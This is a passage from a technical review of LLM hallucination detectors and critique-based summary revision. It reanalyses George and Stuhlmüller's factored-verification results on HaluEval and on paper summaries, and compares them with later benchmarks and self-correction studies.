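Zhang and colleagues attribute such labels to human annotators, who they think accept a summary when most of it is right. That cannot explain HaluEval's labels, because no annotator judged its summaries. Their measurements still help in choosing an aggregation rule. For Qwen3-32B, the largest of the five models, the share of sentences it judged faithful correlated with HaluEval's labels at 0.47, while its weakest-link verdict correlated at 0.39. A strict rule is marked wrong each time it correctly finds an error in a summary labelled faithful. Qwen3-32B's weakest-link verdicts matched HaluEval's labels about 70% of the time, slightly less often than ChatGPT's did in 2023. Faulty labels are probably only part of the reason this much newer model did no better, because it gave its verdicts without any written reasoning. *Do Benchmarks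 Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) argues more generally that people should re-examine the labels of summarisation benchmarks.

Other critics have focused on HaluEval's question-answering part, where an answer's wording can reveal whether it is labeled correct or false. The correct answers are mostly short names, while the false ones are long sentences written by ChatGPT. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.970 for answer length alone, meaning that a randomly chosen false answer is longer than a randomly chosen correct one 97% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. In *PARALLAX* (2026), another measure that uses only the text reached 0.98 on a sample of 500. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) leaves HaluEval out of its tests for this reason.

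The summaries also differ in authorship and, to a lesser extent, in length: the faithful ones average 3.8 sentences and the false ones 3.4. A detector trained on these summaries could learn to recognise ChatGPT's style instead of checking the article. There was little risk of this with George and Stuhlmüller's method, because they fitted only the threshold to the data. The difference in length may even have made detection harder, since the product rule penalises longer texts and the faithful summaries were more often the longer ones.

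### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

LLM-AggreFact, a newer benchmark for checking claims against a given source, combines eleven human-labeled datasets. Its test set contains 29,320 claims, some of which are whole summaries. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a detector accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A detector that accepts every claim therefore scores 50%, however few of the claims are unsupported.

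In *HalluGuard* (2025), Qwen3-32B averages 77.6% over the eleven datasets. By 15 November 2026, the best published average was 79.5%, from nimble-v4-max. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) also report an average of 79.5% for their own system, which splits a claim into parts and asks up to three models questions about them. They work for the company that makes the system, but they finalized it before running the test and released its verdicts on every claim.

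| Balanced accuracy (%) | Qwen3-32B | nimble-v4-max | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eleven datasets | 77.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 69.1 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Answers to experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 60.2 | 60.4 | 60.0 |
| Steps in a chain of reasoning (REVEAL) | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |

The average has risen by only about two points in a year, and scores differ far more between datasets than between most systems. On ExpertQA, all three are only about ten points better than guessing. AggreFact-CNN is the most similar to HaluEval, with summaries of several sentences from the same news collection. The six systems with the highest published averages score between 63.9% and 67.8% on it. GauntletScore scores much higher, but the dataset has only 558 test items.

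*InFi-Check* (2026) also reports scores that differ widely between benchmarks. GPT-4o reaches a balanced accuracy of 90% on the paper's own benchmark but 77% on FRANK, an older set of news summaries with human labels. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 89% and 78% respectively. A score of around 76% on HaluEval therefore cannot be compared directly with 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, and neither score indicates how often a detector would be right on other kinds of text.

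Averages also don't show the balance between false alarms and misses. Hobbs and Hinson scored two of the models inside GauntletScore individually, and each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. An 11% false-alarm rate is a minor problem for single claims but a serious one for long texts under the weakest-link rule. If the mistakes were independent, such a model would flag 37% of fully supported texts with four claims and 69% of those with ten.

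GauntletScore limits false alarms by counting evidence against a claim only when two models agree on it. In a sample of 2,992 claims, it wrongly rejected supported claims 2.7 percentage points less often than the strictest of its three models did alone, but it also caught unsupported claims 2.0 points less often. The difference in balanced accuracy was not statistically significant.

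## Counting unsupported claims in summaries of academic papers

ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false summaries on request, so they can't be used to measure how often models make such errors without being asked to. In a second experiment, George and Stuhlmüller tried to measure how often this happens in the kind of text Elicit produces. They took 200 anonymised search queries from Elicit, each with the abstracts of eight top results, and had GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Claude Instant summarise what the papers found on the question. Each summary had to cite a paper for every claim. Nobody had labelled these summaries, so the measured error rates depend on the verifier's accuracy.

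In a simplified example, a summary of two papers answers the question of how creatine, a food supplement, affects cognition. It opens with the general conclusion that creatine may help. It then cites Ling (2009) for better performance on several cognitive tasks, with a warning that the results need replication, and Benton (2010) for better memory in vegetarians but not in meat eaters.

The models were prompted to include only findings that directly answer the question and to use "varied and engaging language". Asking for engaging language may have encouraged some embellishment, so the results reflect this prompt as well as the models.

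### What the shortcuts could hide

George and Stuhlmüller took three shortcuts to save computing costs. They treated each sentence as a claim, showed the verifier only the cited abstracts, and checked only sentences with citations, which almost all sentences had. They report no test of how these shortcuts affected accuracy.

Treating each sentence as one claim probably lowers the count. The sentence about Benton makes one claim about vegetarians and another about meat-eaters, and if both were wrong, the check would still count one hallucination. A model that packs several findings into each sentence can therefore get a lower count than one that spreads the same errors over more sentences. Without a decomposer to reword the sentences, a verifier may also have to guess what a phrase like "this effect" refers to.

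The check skips sentences without citations, so it would ignore the opening conclusion of the creatine summary. Few sentences were skipped, but overall conclusions are probably overrepresented among them because no single paper supports such a conclusion. A reader in a hurry may remember only the overall conclusion.

Restricting the verifier to the cited abstracts can raise the count. If the summary attributed Benton's finding to Ling, the verifier would flag the sentence even though another of the eight abstracts supports it. The wrong citation would mislead anyone who followed it, but the model would not have made up the finding. The restriction can also let a one-sided summary pass. If a third abstract reported that creatine had no effect, a verifier checking the sentence about Ling would not be given that abstract.

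### The counts

The table gives the results for the models' first drafts. When the models revised these drafts, all four counts fell. The adjusted figures are George and Stuhlmüller's best guess at the true number.

| Model | Hallucinations per summary, reported | Hallucinations per summary, adjusted | Summaries with at least one reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.26 | 0.84 | 63.25% |
| ChatGPT | 0.93 | 0.62 | 54% |
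| Claude 2 | 2.32 | 1.55 | 83% |
| Claude Instant | 2.35 | 1.57 | 87% |

On these figures ChatGPT was the most accurate of the four, ahead of the stronger GPT-4. But the models did not all have the same judge. ChatGPT alone judged the Claude summaries, while the figures for GPT-4 and ChatGPT are averages over both of them as judges. The appendix to the paper gives the separate counts:

| Summaries written by | Reported with GPT-4 as judge | Reported with ChatGPT as judge |
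|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.55 | 0.84 |
| ChatGPT | 0.89 | 0.97 |

GPT-4's summaries had a higher error count than ChatGPT's when GPT-4 was the judge but a lower one when ChatGPT was, so the experiment does not show which model was more accurate. There is stronger evidence that the Claude models made more errors, because ChatGPT judged all four models and flagged more than twice as many sentences in the Claude summaries as in the others. But George and Stuhlmüller do not report how long the summaries were, and a longer summary has more sentences that can be wrong.

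GPT-4's published average of 1.26 also seems to be wrong. The mean of 1.55 and 0.84 is about 1.20. The published figure is the mean of 1.55 and 0.97, which is ChatGPT's count for its own summaries. GPT-4's average percentage of summaries with an error has the same mistake and should be 58.75%. With the correct average, GPT-4's adjusted count would be 0.80, so the mistake makes little difference.

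### Testing the two-thirds adjustment

Because the method had reached only 76% accuracy on HaluEval, George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred claims that GPT-4 had judged. They agreed with every "supported" verdict but with only 66% of the "unsupported" ones, so they multiplied all the reported counts by two thirds.

Let F be the number of claims per summary that the verifier flags and A the number that it accepts. If p is the share of flagged claims that really are unsupported, and m is the share of accepted claims that are unsupported, then

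true count = p × F + m × A

The adjustment sets p to two thirds and m to zero for every model and both judges.

A single value of p cannot be right for both judges. On the same GPT-4 summaries, GPT-4's count was 1.55 and ChatGPT's was 0.84, so multiplying each by two thirds gives 1.03 and 0.56. George and Stuhlmüller measured p on GPT-4's verdicts, so suppose 1.03 is correct. ChatGPT's count would then need to be multiplied by 1.23 instead of two thirds. On ChatGPT's own summaries, the same reasoning gives a multiplier of 0.61. Only ChatGPT judged the Claude summaries, and nobody knows which multiplier suits them. Any value from 0.61 to 1.23 would be possible, which would put the count for Claude 2 between about 1.4 and 2.9.

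The sample was also small, and George and Stuhlmüller do not report how many of the claims GPT-4 had flagged. If it had flagged 50, a 95% confidence interval for the 66% would run from about 52% to 78%, and GPT-4's adjusted count would lie between about 0.66 and 0.98.

Setting m to zero is riskier, because the verifier accepts far more sentences than it flags. Finding no errors among 50 accepted claims is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Suppose GPT-4's summaries averaged ten cited sentences each, of which the verifier flagged 1.26 and accepted 8.74. If 5% of the accepted sentences were unsupported, they would add 0.44 errors. The true count would then be 1.28, slightly higher than the reported 1.26, so adjusting the count downward would have been a mistake.

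The human checkers were not independent of GPT-4 either. In their post on the work, George and Stuhlmüller report that people at first missed over half of the true hallucinations and found them only after reading the model's reasoning. This suggests, as the paper says, that critiques help people find errors. But the checkers also reached their 66% agreement after reading GPT-4's case against each claim it rejected, and a persuasive critique could have led them to reject a sound claim. When GPT-4 accepted a claim, its reasoning pointed to no error, so the checkers had to rely on their own reading, which had missed most of the errors elsewhere. Their agreement with every "supported" verdict is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 missed nothing. Specialists who judged the claims without seeing GPT-4's output would have been a better test.

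### Errors that people overlook

George and Stuhlmüller think that they would have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's critiques, and that non-experts would miss them too. They name four kinds:

- The summary cites two abstracts for a claim that only one of them supports.
- It slightly exaggerates a finding.
- It mistakes the purpose of a study for its outcome.
- It implies a link between two independent findings.

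One summary stated that Propper (2002) found shorter waiting times for patients of GP fundholders, family doctors with budgets to pay for some hospital services. According to GPT-4's critique, the abstract mentions only that the study investigates whether these doctors secured shorter waits, not what it found. Another summary correctly reported Giuntella's (2015) finding that immigration reduced waiting times for outpatient referrals. It added that policies affecting "population dynamics" can indirectly change waiting times and therefore healthcare costs. GPT-4 flagged this as a possibly reasonable inference that the abstract does not directly support.

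Each of these sentences adds one to the count, but some could do more harm than others. The full paper by Propper may well report shorter waits, in which case the badly sourced sentence would still tell the reader something true. A slight exaggeration could matter more if a doctor acted on it. Exaggeration is also common in later models. Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the prompt asked for accuracy.

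Elicit's non-expert contractors agreed on unsupported claims only 38% of the time, but George and Stuhlmüller do not explain how they calculated this figure or how many claims it covers. If it is the usual measure of agreement on one category, overall agreement could still be high. Suppose two contractors judge 100 claims and each flags 13 as unsupported, including five that both flag. They agree on 84 of the 100 claims, but each flags only 38% of the claims the other flags.

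### More recent error rates

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest recent measurement. Ten models, mostly from 2024, summarised individual abstracts about prostate cancer. Five models then judged each fact from the summaries, and a fact counted as a hallucination if at least three rejected it. On average, 9.6% of the facts in a summary were hallucinations (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 12.7%). Some of the researchers work for the drug company Pfizer or for Digital Science, a research software company.

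This is a rate per fact, whereas the 2023 figures are counts per summary, and we can't convert between them without knowing how many sentences the summaries had. An adjusted count of 0.84 would be 8% of the sentences in a ten-sentence summary but 14% in a six-sentence one. Converting the rate into a count is also unreliable. Stenzl and colleagues had about 100 facts per summary, presumably because five models each extracted a list of about 20. At 9.6%, a list of 20 would contain about two unsupported facts, which is more than the adjusted count for any of the 2023 models. But one faulty sentence can contain several unsupported facts, and the ten summarisers included some very small models, so the higher number does not mean that models have become worse.

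How partly supported claims are counted could make an even larger difference. George and Stuhlmüller counted them as unsupported. Stenzl and colleagues let the human experts who checked a sample label a fact "partly ok", but merged this label with "ok". *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,649 citations. According to one model judge, 37.4% of the cited papers supported the claim, 46.7% supported it partly and 15.9% did not support it. The error rate is therefore 63% under George and Stuhlmüller's rule and 16% if partial support is enough. A second judge found that 10.6% of the papers did not support the claim.

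Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, tested how much the choice of verifier matters. Their task resembles the eight-abstract one because the answers draw on several papers and the verifier compares each cited sentence with the passage it cites. Five verifiers judged the same answers, and the share of citations they found unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of them also judged the same 300 sentences. Their agreement on which citations to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, and one verifier found support for 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged.

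Human specialists do not fully solve this problem. The experts in the study by Stenzl and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Goo and colleagues' results also give a reason to distrust correction factors like the two thirds, because their strictest verifier's error rate on one set of claims was a poor guide to its error rate on another. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, the verifier accepted only 25% of supported claims. If it had been as strict with the AI-written answers, it would have flagged three quarters of the supported sentences, but it flagged at most about 18% of all sentences.

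Other recent measurements also differ in their sources. *MagTrace* (2026), on magnetic order in materials, compares claims with the cited abstracts, as the 2023 experiment did. For two AI systems that searched the literature, the abstract contradicted the claim in 5% and 7% of citations. Abstracts that did not address the claim were even more common, so the unsupported shares must have been above 10% and 13%.

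Rates of unsupported claims are much higher in long reports based on web pages. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in *Cited but Not Verified* and found that between 24% and 77% of the claims passed a check against the cited page. Their program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so sentences that George and Stuhlmüller would have skipped could count as errors here.

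Elicit has published newer figures for its own reports, which are longer than the 2023 summaries. According to Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5*, from December 2025, 31% of the claims in that model's reports were poorly supported, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company does not describe how it graded the claims. In an earlier evaluation, Elicit paid 17 researchers with PhDs to grade the five most important claims in each report. Elicit's own reports scored 3.8 out of 5 for citation support, with partial support counted as half a point. Measuring how much models have improved since 2023 would require a test with the same abstracts, rules and verifier.

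George and Stuhlmüller did not measure how often people make such errors. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), experts graded 375 statements from AI-written articles about human genes and from the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing which were which. The citations did not support 13.5% of the AI's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Stenzl and colleagues found a higher rate, 40.6%, in plain-language summaries written by people, although these covered different papers. They suspect that the writers added background for lay readers that was missing from the abstracts.

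## Correcting summaries with critiques from strong and weak models

George and Stuhlmüller also sent the critiques back to the models that had written the summaries. Their revision procedure has three steps:

1. The critic receives each cited sentence with the abstracts it cites, writes a critique, and decides whether the abstracts support the sentence.
2. A program drops the critiques of supported sentences and joins the rest into one message, in which each critique follows the sentence it concerns. George and Stuhlmüller call this message a factored critique.
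3. The model that wrote the summary corrects it. The prompt tells it to incorporate each piece of feedback and keep everything else the same.

If the critic flags nothing, the summary stays unchanged. The published revision prompt leaves out the critic's corrected sentences, so the summarising model has to work out each correction itself.

For example, the critique of the sentence about Giuntella's immigration study accepts the finding on waiting times and objects only to the lesson about population policy. A model that follows the critique can keep the first half of the sentence and delete the second.

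The number of reported errors fell for all four models:

| Model | Reported errors per summary after revision | Change from first draft | Summaries that still had at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.69 | −45% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 0.735 | −21% | 42% |
| Claude 2 | 1.43 | −38% | 71.5% |
| Claude Instant | 1.86 | −21% | 81.5% |

In their post, George and Stuhlmüller give an average reduction of 35%, which leaves out Claude Instant. With all four models it is 31%.

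### Criticising the whole summary at once

For comparison, GPT-4 read all the abstracts and its own summary, wrote feedback on the whole summary, and revised it. This raised the average number of detected errors from 1.55 to 2.13. GPT-4 was the judge for the starting count of 1.55, so the comparable result for factored critiques is the 0.51 with GPT-4 as both critic and judge, not the average of 0.69.

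The gap is large, but splitting may not be the reason. The baseline critic was told to give "VERY harsh long and detailed" feedback. To follow that instruction, a model has to find fault even with a faultless summary, whereas the critic of single sentences could answer that the abstract supports the sentence. The baseline critic also had to search all the abstracts instead of only the cited ones. Either difference could have made the baseline worse. The revised summaries may also have been longer, which would have given the judge more sentences to flag, but George and Stuhlmüller do not report their length.

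Other research suggests that the demand for harshness matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an AI examiner in medical education that graded leniently until instructed to be stricter, and warns that model judges sometimes fabricate flaws. A model that receives unjustified criticism may give up correct statements. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), researchers told a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. If a summariser responded the same way when ten sentences were criticised and nine were right, it would spoil two or three of the correct sentences and probably leave the wrong one uncorrected. However, the chemistry model received only a verdict, while GPT-4 received reasons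 that it could compare with the abstracts.

George and Stuhlmüller considered their baseline consistent with a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that models of GPT-4's generation struggled to correct their own reasoning. That finding no longer holds in general. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a separate self-critique step improved revision in most mathematical settings tested. The step raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 problems.

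Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a fairer baseline for summaries in *MAMM-Refine*. They had GPT-4o revise summaries of interviews (MediaSum), council meetings (MeetingBank) and instructional conversations (UltraChat), with and without critiques of individual sentences. MiniCheck, a model trained to compare sentences with documents, scored the results, so the model that wrote the critiques did not also score the revisions.

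| Average MiniCheck score | MediaSum | MeetingBank | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o revises without critiques | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o revises from its own critiques | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4o revises from Claude's critiques, after both models have looked for errors | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Without critiques, revision made the summaries less faithful on two of the three datasets, even though nobody had asked for harsh feedback. With critiques of single sentences, revision made the summaries on those two datasets more faithful. This supports George and Stuhlmüller's method, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of splitting the summary either, because it has no condition in which a neutral critic comments on the whole summary.

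Wan and colleagues also found that deciding whether a sentence contains an error is harder than describing the error. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were told that a sentence was unfaithful, their critiques named the same error as the human annotators 95% and 98.5% of the time, as judged by GPT-4o. When the models first had to find the unfaithful sentences, these figures fell to 67% and 68%, mostly because they overlooked the error. A critic that assumes there are errors might therefore describe more of the real ones. But this test contained only faulty sentences, so it doesn't measure how many errors such a critic would invent in sound ones.

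### When the critic is also the judge

The appendix to George and Stuhlmüller's paper reports the results by critic and by judge. The critic is the model whose critiques guide the revision, and the judge is the model that counts the errors afterwards.

| Summary and revision by | Critic | Errors with GPT-4 as judge | Errors with ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | none | 0.89 | 0.97 |
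| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4 | none | 1.55 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 1.19 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.51 | not reported |

When GPT-4 judged ChatGPT's summaries, it counted half as many errors after they were corrected using its own critiques, but slightly more than before when the critiques came from ChatGPT. ChatGPT as judge found fewer errors after its own critiques than after GPT-4's. Over the whole table, error counts fell by 53% when the same model was critic and judge, and by 11% when the two were different models.

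Part of the larger reduction probably comes from agreement between the critic and the judge. Suppose a critic wrongly flags a sound sentence and the summariser rewrites it. If the same model is the judge, it will probably not flag the new version, so the error count falls although the summary had no error there. If the critic misses a real error, the same model will probably miss it again as judge. If the summariser made every change requested, a perfectly consistent critic could bring its own count down to zero, however inaccurate it was at finding errors.

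The 11% figure, by contrast, is biased low because GPT-4's count includes its own false alarms, which a revision based on ChatGPT's critiques had no reason to remove. If a third of GPT-4's flags on ChatGPT's first drafts were wrong, even a perfect revision would only lower the count from 0.89 to about 0.30. The true reduction therefore probably lies between 11% and 53%.

The rise from 0.89 to 0.98 and the fall from 0.97 to 0.85 could also both be due to chance. If the number of errors per summary varies about as much as a Poisson distribution implies, the difference between two averages over 200 summaries has a standard error of roughly 0.1.

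George and Stuhlmüller conclude in their post that strong models write better critiques, while weaker ones can write and revise the summaries. GPT-4's counts support this, but by ChatGPT's counts, ChatGPT was the better critic. GPT-4 was the better verifier on HaluEval, which is a reason to give its counts more weight, but that reason is weaker when GPT-4 judges the effect of its own critiques. The paper's claim that GPT-4 wrote the most accurate summaries after revision is also doubtful, because GPT-4's average covers three combinations of critic and judge while ChatGPT's covers four. On the three they share, the averages are nearly equal, at 0.69 and 0.70.

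A judge from another company would have helped, but it might not have been fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. The effect was strongest for models from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between different kinds of judge from different vendors. Wan and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude looking for unfaithful sentences together were 1.6 to 2.5 points more accurate than Claude alone, while pairing two copies of the same model brought almost no benefit.

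### The adjustment after revision

George and Stuhlmüller multiplied the revised counts by two thirds, as they had done with the first drafts. This gave 0.46 errors per summary for GPT-4, 0.49 for ChatGPT, 0.95 for Claude 2 and 1.24 for Claude Instant. But the share of flags that are correct depends on how many errors there are to find. Let e be the share of sentences that are unsupported, c the share of unsupported sentences that the judge flags, and f the share of supported sentences that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is then

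p = c × e / (c × e + f × (1 − e))

If revision removes real errors, e falls, and p falls with it.

Suppose each of GPT-4's summaries has ten checked sentences and the judge catches every unsupported one. In the first drafts, 0.84 of the 1.26 flags per summary are correct and 0.42 are false alarms, so the judge wrongly flags about 4.6% of the supported sentences. If that rate stays the same after revision, about 0.45 of the remaining 0.69 flags are false alarms and only 0.24 are correct. The true count would be about half the published 0.46, and the adjustment would have understated the benefit of revision.

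Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that avoids this problem. In the present notation, with r for the share of all sentences that the judge flags, it is

e = (r − f) / (c − f)

People have to label a sample to estimate c and f, but the sample doesn't need to have the same error rate as the texts under test. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues, the corrected estimate stayed unbiased when the two error rates differed, but a method that carried over the share of correct verdicts, as the two-thirds rule does, became biased. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed that the correction stays valid when the error rate changes, but noted that it becomes imprecise when the judge is poor at telling right from wrong.

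The correction assumes that c and f stay the same after revision, but they probably do not when the judge was also the critic. Revision has already removed many of the sentences that this judge would flag, rightly or wrongly, and left the errors it misses. Both c and f would then be lower than in the first drafts. If the critic were fully consistent and the summariser fixed everything it flagged, the judge would flag nothing, and any multiple of its count would be zero even though the missed errors remained. The two-thirds rule would then overstate the benefit. Only human labels for a sample of revised summaries could show which bias is larger, and George and Stuhlmüller do not report a separate check of this kind.

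### Checking answers without seeing the draft

Hiding the draft from a critic can make it more independent. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) tests this with Llama 65B. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft. For example, if the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, the model asks where she was born, answers "Chicago", and leaves her out of the revised list.

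George and Stuhlmüller call the method effectively the same as theirs, but it has no source document, so Llama had to answer from memory. Llama also answered open questions, whereas their verifier sees the claim and accepts or rejects it.

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model writes both the questions and the answers in response to a single prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers all the questions together in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, also without the draft. For biographies, they also tried a factored version with a cross-check, in which the model is given further prompts to compare each answer with the draft before the revision.

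| | Lists from Wikidata (precision) | Lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | Short factual questions (F1) | Biographies (% of facts supported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 63.7 |
| Factored with cross-check | not tested | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

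(F1 combines precision and recall. An automatic fact-checker with access to retrieved documents scored the biographies.)

Hiding the draft helped on every task, which is consistent with models repeating mistakes they can see. Giving each question its own prompt had no clear further benefit, since the two-step version did better on one kind of list and the factored version on the other, and each test had only about 55 questions. For biographies, the cross-check added 7.7 points, while the joint and factored versions differed by 2.9 points.

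On the Wikipedia categories, the factored version was also more precise with open questions (0.22) than with yes-or-no questions (0.19). In some examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact the question contained. George and Stuhlmüller's verifier might have the same tendency, although the abstract in its prompt gives it a better basis for disagreeing.

Revision also made the texts shorter. With the cross-check, the average number of facts in a biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying by the share supported suggests that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, while supported ones fell only from 9.3 to 8.8. The two-step method removed a larger share of correct content from the Wikidata lists, where the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68 but more than a third of the right names disappeared too. George and Stuhlmüller counted only errors per summary, so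 a model could have lowered its count by deleting every sentence the critic flagged. They told the models to keep the rest unchanged but do not report how much useful content survived.

Hiding the draft does not correct errors that the model would make with or without seeing it. Llama answered about 70% of the individual questions about the Wikidata lists correctly, although only 17% of the names in its drafts belonged on those lists. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a correct answer about a birthplace can show that a name is wrong, but they suggest that Llama could answer more accurately than its drafts showed. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method may confirm an error when the model cannot supply the correct answer.

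### Weak critics and stronger writers

The most interesting result for scalable oversight in George and Stuhlmüller's table comes from having the weaker ChatGPT criticise GPT-4's summaries. With GPT-4 as judge, errors fell from 1.55 to 1.19 per summary, a drop of about three standard errors on the rough estimate above, and the critic was not judging its own work. But the share of summaries with at least one reported error fell only from 69.5% to 67%, so the critiques reduced the number of errors without making many summaries error-free.

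ChatGPT's critiques produced no such improvement in its own summaries when GPT-4 was the judge. GPT-4 may have been better than ChatGPT at using good advice and ignoring bad advice. It may also have found errors itself when rereading the abstracts. Separating these explanations would have required GPT-4 to revise its summaries without a critique, under an equally neutral prompt.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a weak critic can help a stronger model by pointing it in a useful direction, without solving the task or finding every error. They tested this on science questions (GPQA Diamond), on instructions with checkable requirements (IFEval) and on competition mathematics (AIME). The strong model answered, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it.

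| Test | Strong model and weak critic | First answer correct | Revised answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 50.5% | 52.0% |
| IFEval | Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on AIME is two of 60 problems, and the weak critic could solve only 40% of them itself. Only the improvement on IFEval is large, and again there is no test in which the strong model revises without a critique. Another comparison suggests that much of this improvement comes from having a second attempt. Jin and colleagues picked out critiques that had turned a right answer into a wrong one and reused them on other attempts at the same task. With sixteen attempts per task, the strong model produced at least one correct response to 78% of the IFEval tasks without critiques and to 88% with these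 misleading ones. On GPQA, with four attempts, misleading critiques lowered that share from 75% to 68%.

Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to answer as it would after a critique. In the best case, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. However, they kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct, and an overseer who cannot judge the answers could not apply that filter. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) has a similar limitation. It improved a stronger model by training it on a weaker model's revisions, but the critiques that guided those revisions used the correct answers.

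Repeating the process may not help either. *RealCritic* (2025) tested several rounds of critique and found that the benefit declined steadily for three models, including Llama 3.1 70B, while o1-mini kept its gains.

A poor critic may also harm a stronger writer more. In *Opera* (2026), a critic sent notes to coding agents while they worked. All the agents improved on average, and the stronger ones solved more tasks that they had previously failed. But they also failed more often on tasks they would otherwise have solved, possibly because they acted on the notes more readily. If summarisers behave the same way, a weak critic's false alarms will do more damage as summarisers improve.

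## Whether splitting a text improves the check

On HaluEval, checking each claim separately helped ChatGPT far more than GPT-4. On FELM, a benchmark of ChatGPT's answers with labelled errors, splitting the answers into claims made ChatGPT's checks more accurate and GPT-4's less accurate. One group reported that splitting improved checks of statements from Wikipedia, but a second group used the same dataset and the same way of splitting with other verifiers and found no consistent benefit. Hu and colleagues tried to explain these conflicting results by varying the texts, the decomposer and the verifier within one pipeline.

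### Four datasets and three verifiers

Two of the four datasets contain single statements of about 35 tokens (words or parts of words). WICE has sentences from Wikipedia, and CLAIMDECOMP has political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The other two contain whole chatbot answers. Those in FELM come from ChatGPT and average 67 tokens, while those in BINGCHAT come from Microsoft's Bing Chat and average 352.

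GPT-4o-mini split each text into claims, using one of three prompts from earlier fact-checking projects. The FactScore prompt is designed to extract the smallest possible facts and produced the most claims, almost 58 per BINGCHAT answer. The VeriScore prompt is designed to extract only claims that a fact-checker could verify, and produced 23. The third prompt, Wice, comes from the project that built the WICE dataset. A search then found evidence for each claim, and one of three verifiers scored the claim between 0 and 1. AlignScore is the weakest of the three on most of the datasets. MiniCheck-7B is a newer specialised model, and GPT-4o-mini is a general one. For the whole-text check, the unsplit text went through the same search and verifier.

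To combine the scores s₁, …, sₙ of n claims, Hu and colleagues took their harmonic mean:

H = n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The text passes if H, the harmonic mean of the claim scores, is above 0.5. Suppose three claims score 0.95 and a fourth scores 0.30. A rule based on the minimum would reject the text, but H is 0.62, so the text passes. If the fourth claim scores 0.05, H drops to 0.17 and the text fails.

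This tolerance grows with the number of claims. If all the other claims in a text of n claims score 1, a single bad claim makes the text fail only if it scores below 1/(n + 1). That limit is 0.2 for four claims but about 0.017 for 58.

The table gives Hu and colleagues' results as balanced accuracy in percent, so 50 is no better than guessing. (They did not run GPT-4o-mini as a verifier on WICE, because its prompt was written for Google results.)

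| Dataset | Verifier | Whole text | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WICE | AlignScore | 54.80 | 52.17 | 56.26 | 56.87 |
| WICE | MiniCheck | 80.01 | 74.74 | 76.81 | 71.11 |
| CLAIMDECOMP | AlignScore | 51.38 | 53.93 | 55.17 | 56.52 |
| CLAIMDECOMP | MiniCheck | 59.50 | 59.34 | 59.22 | 56.72 |
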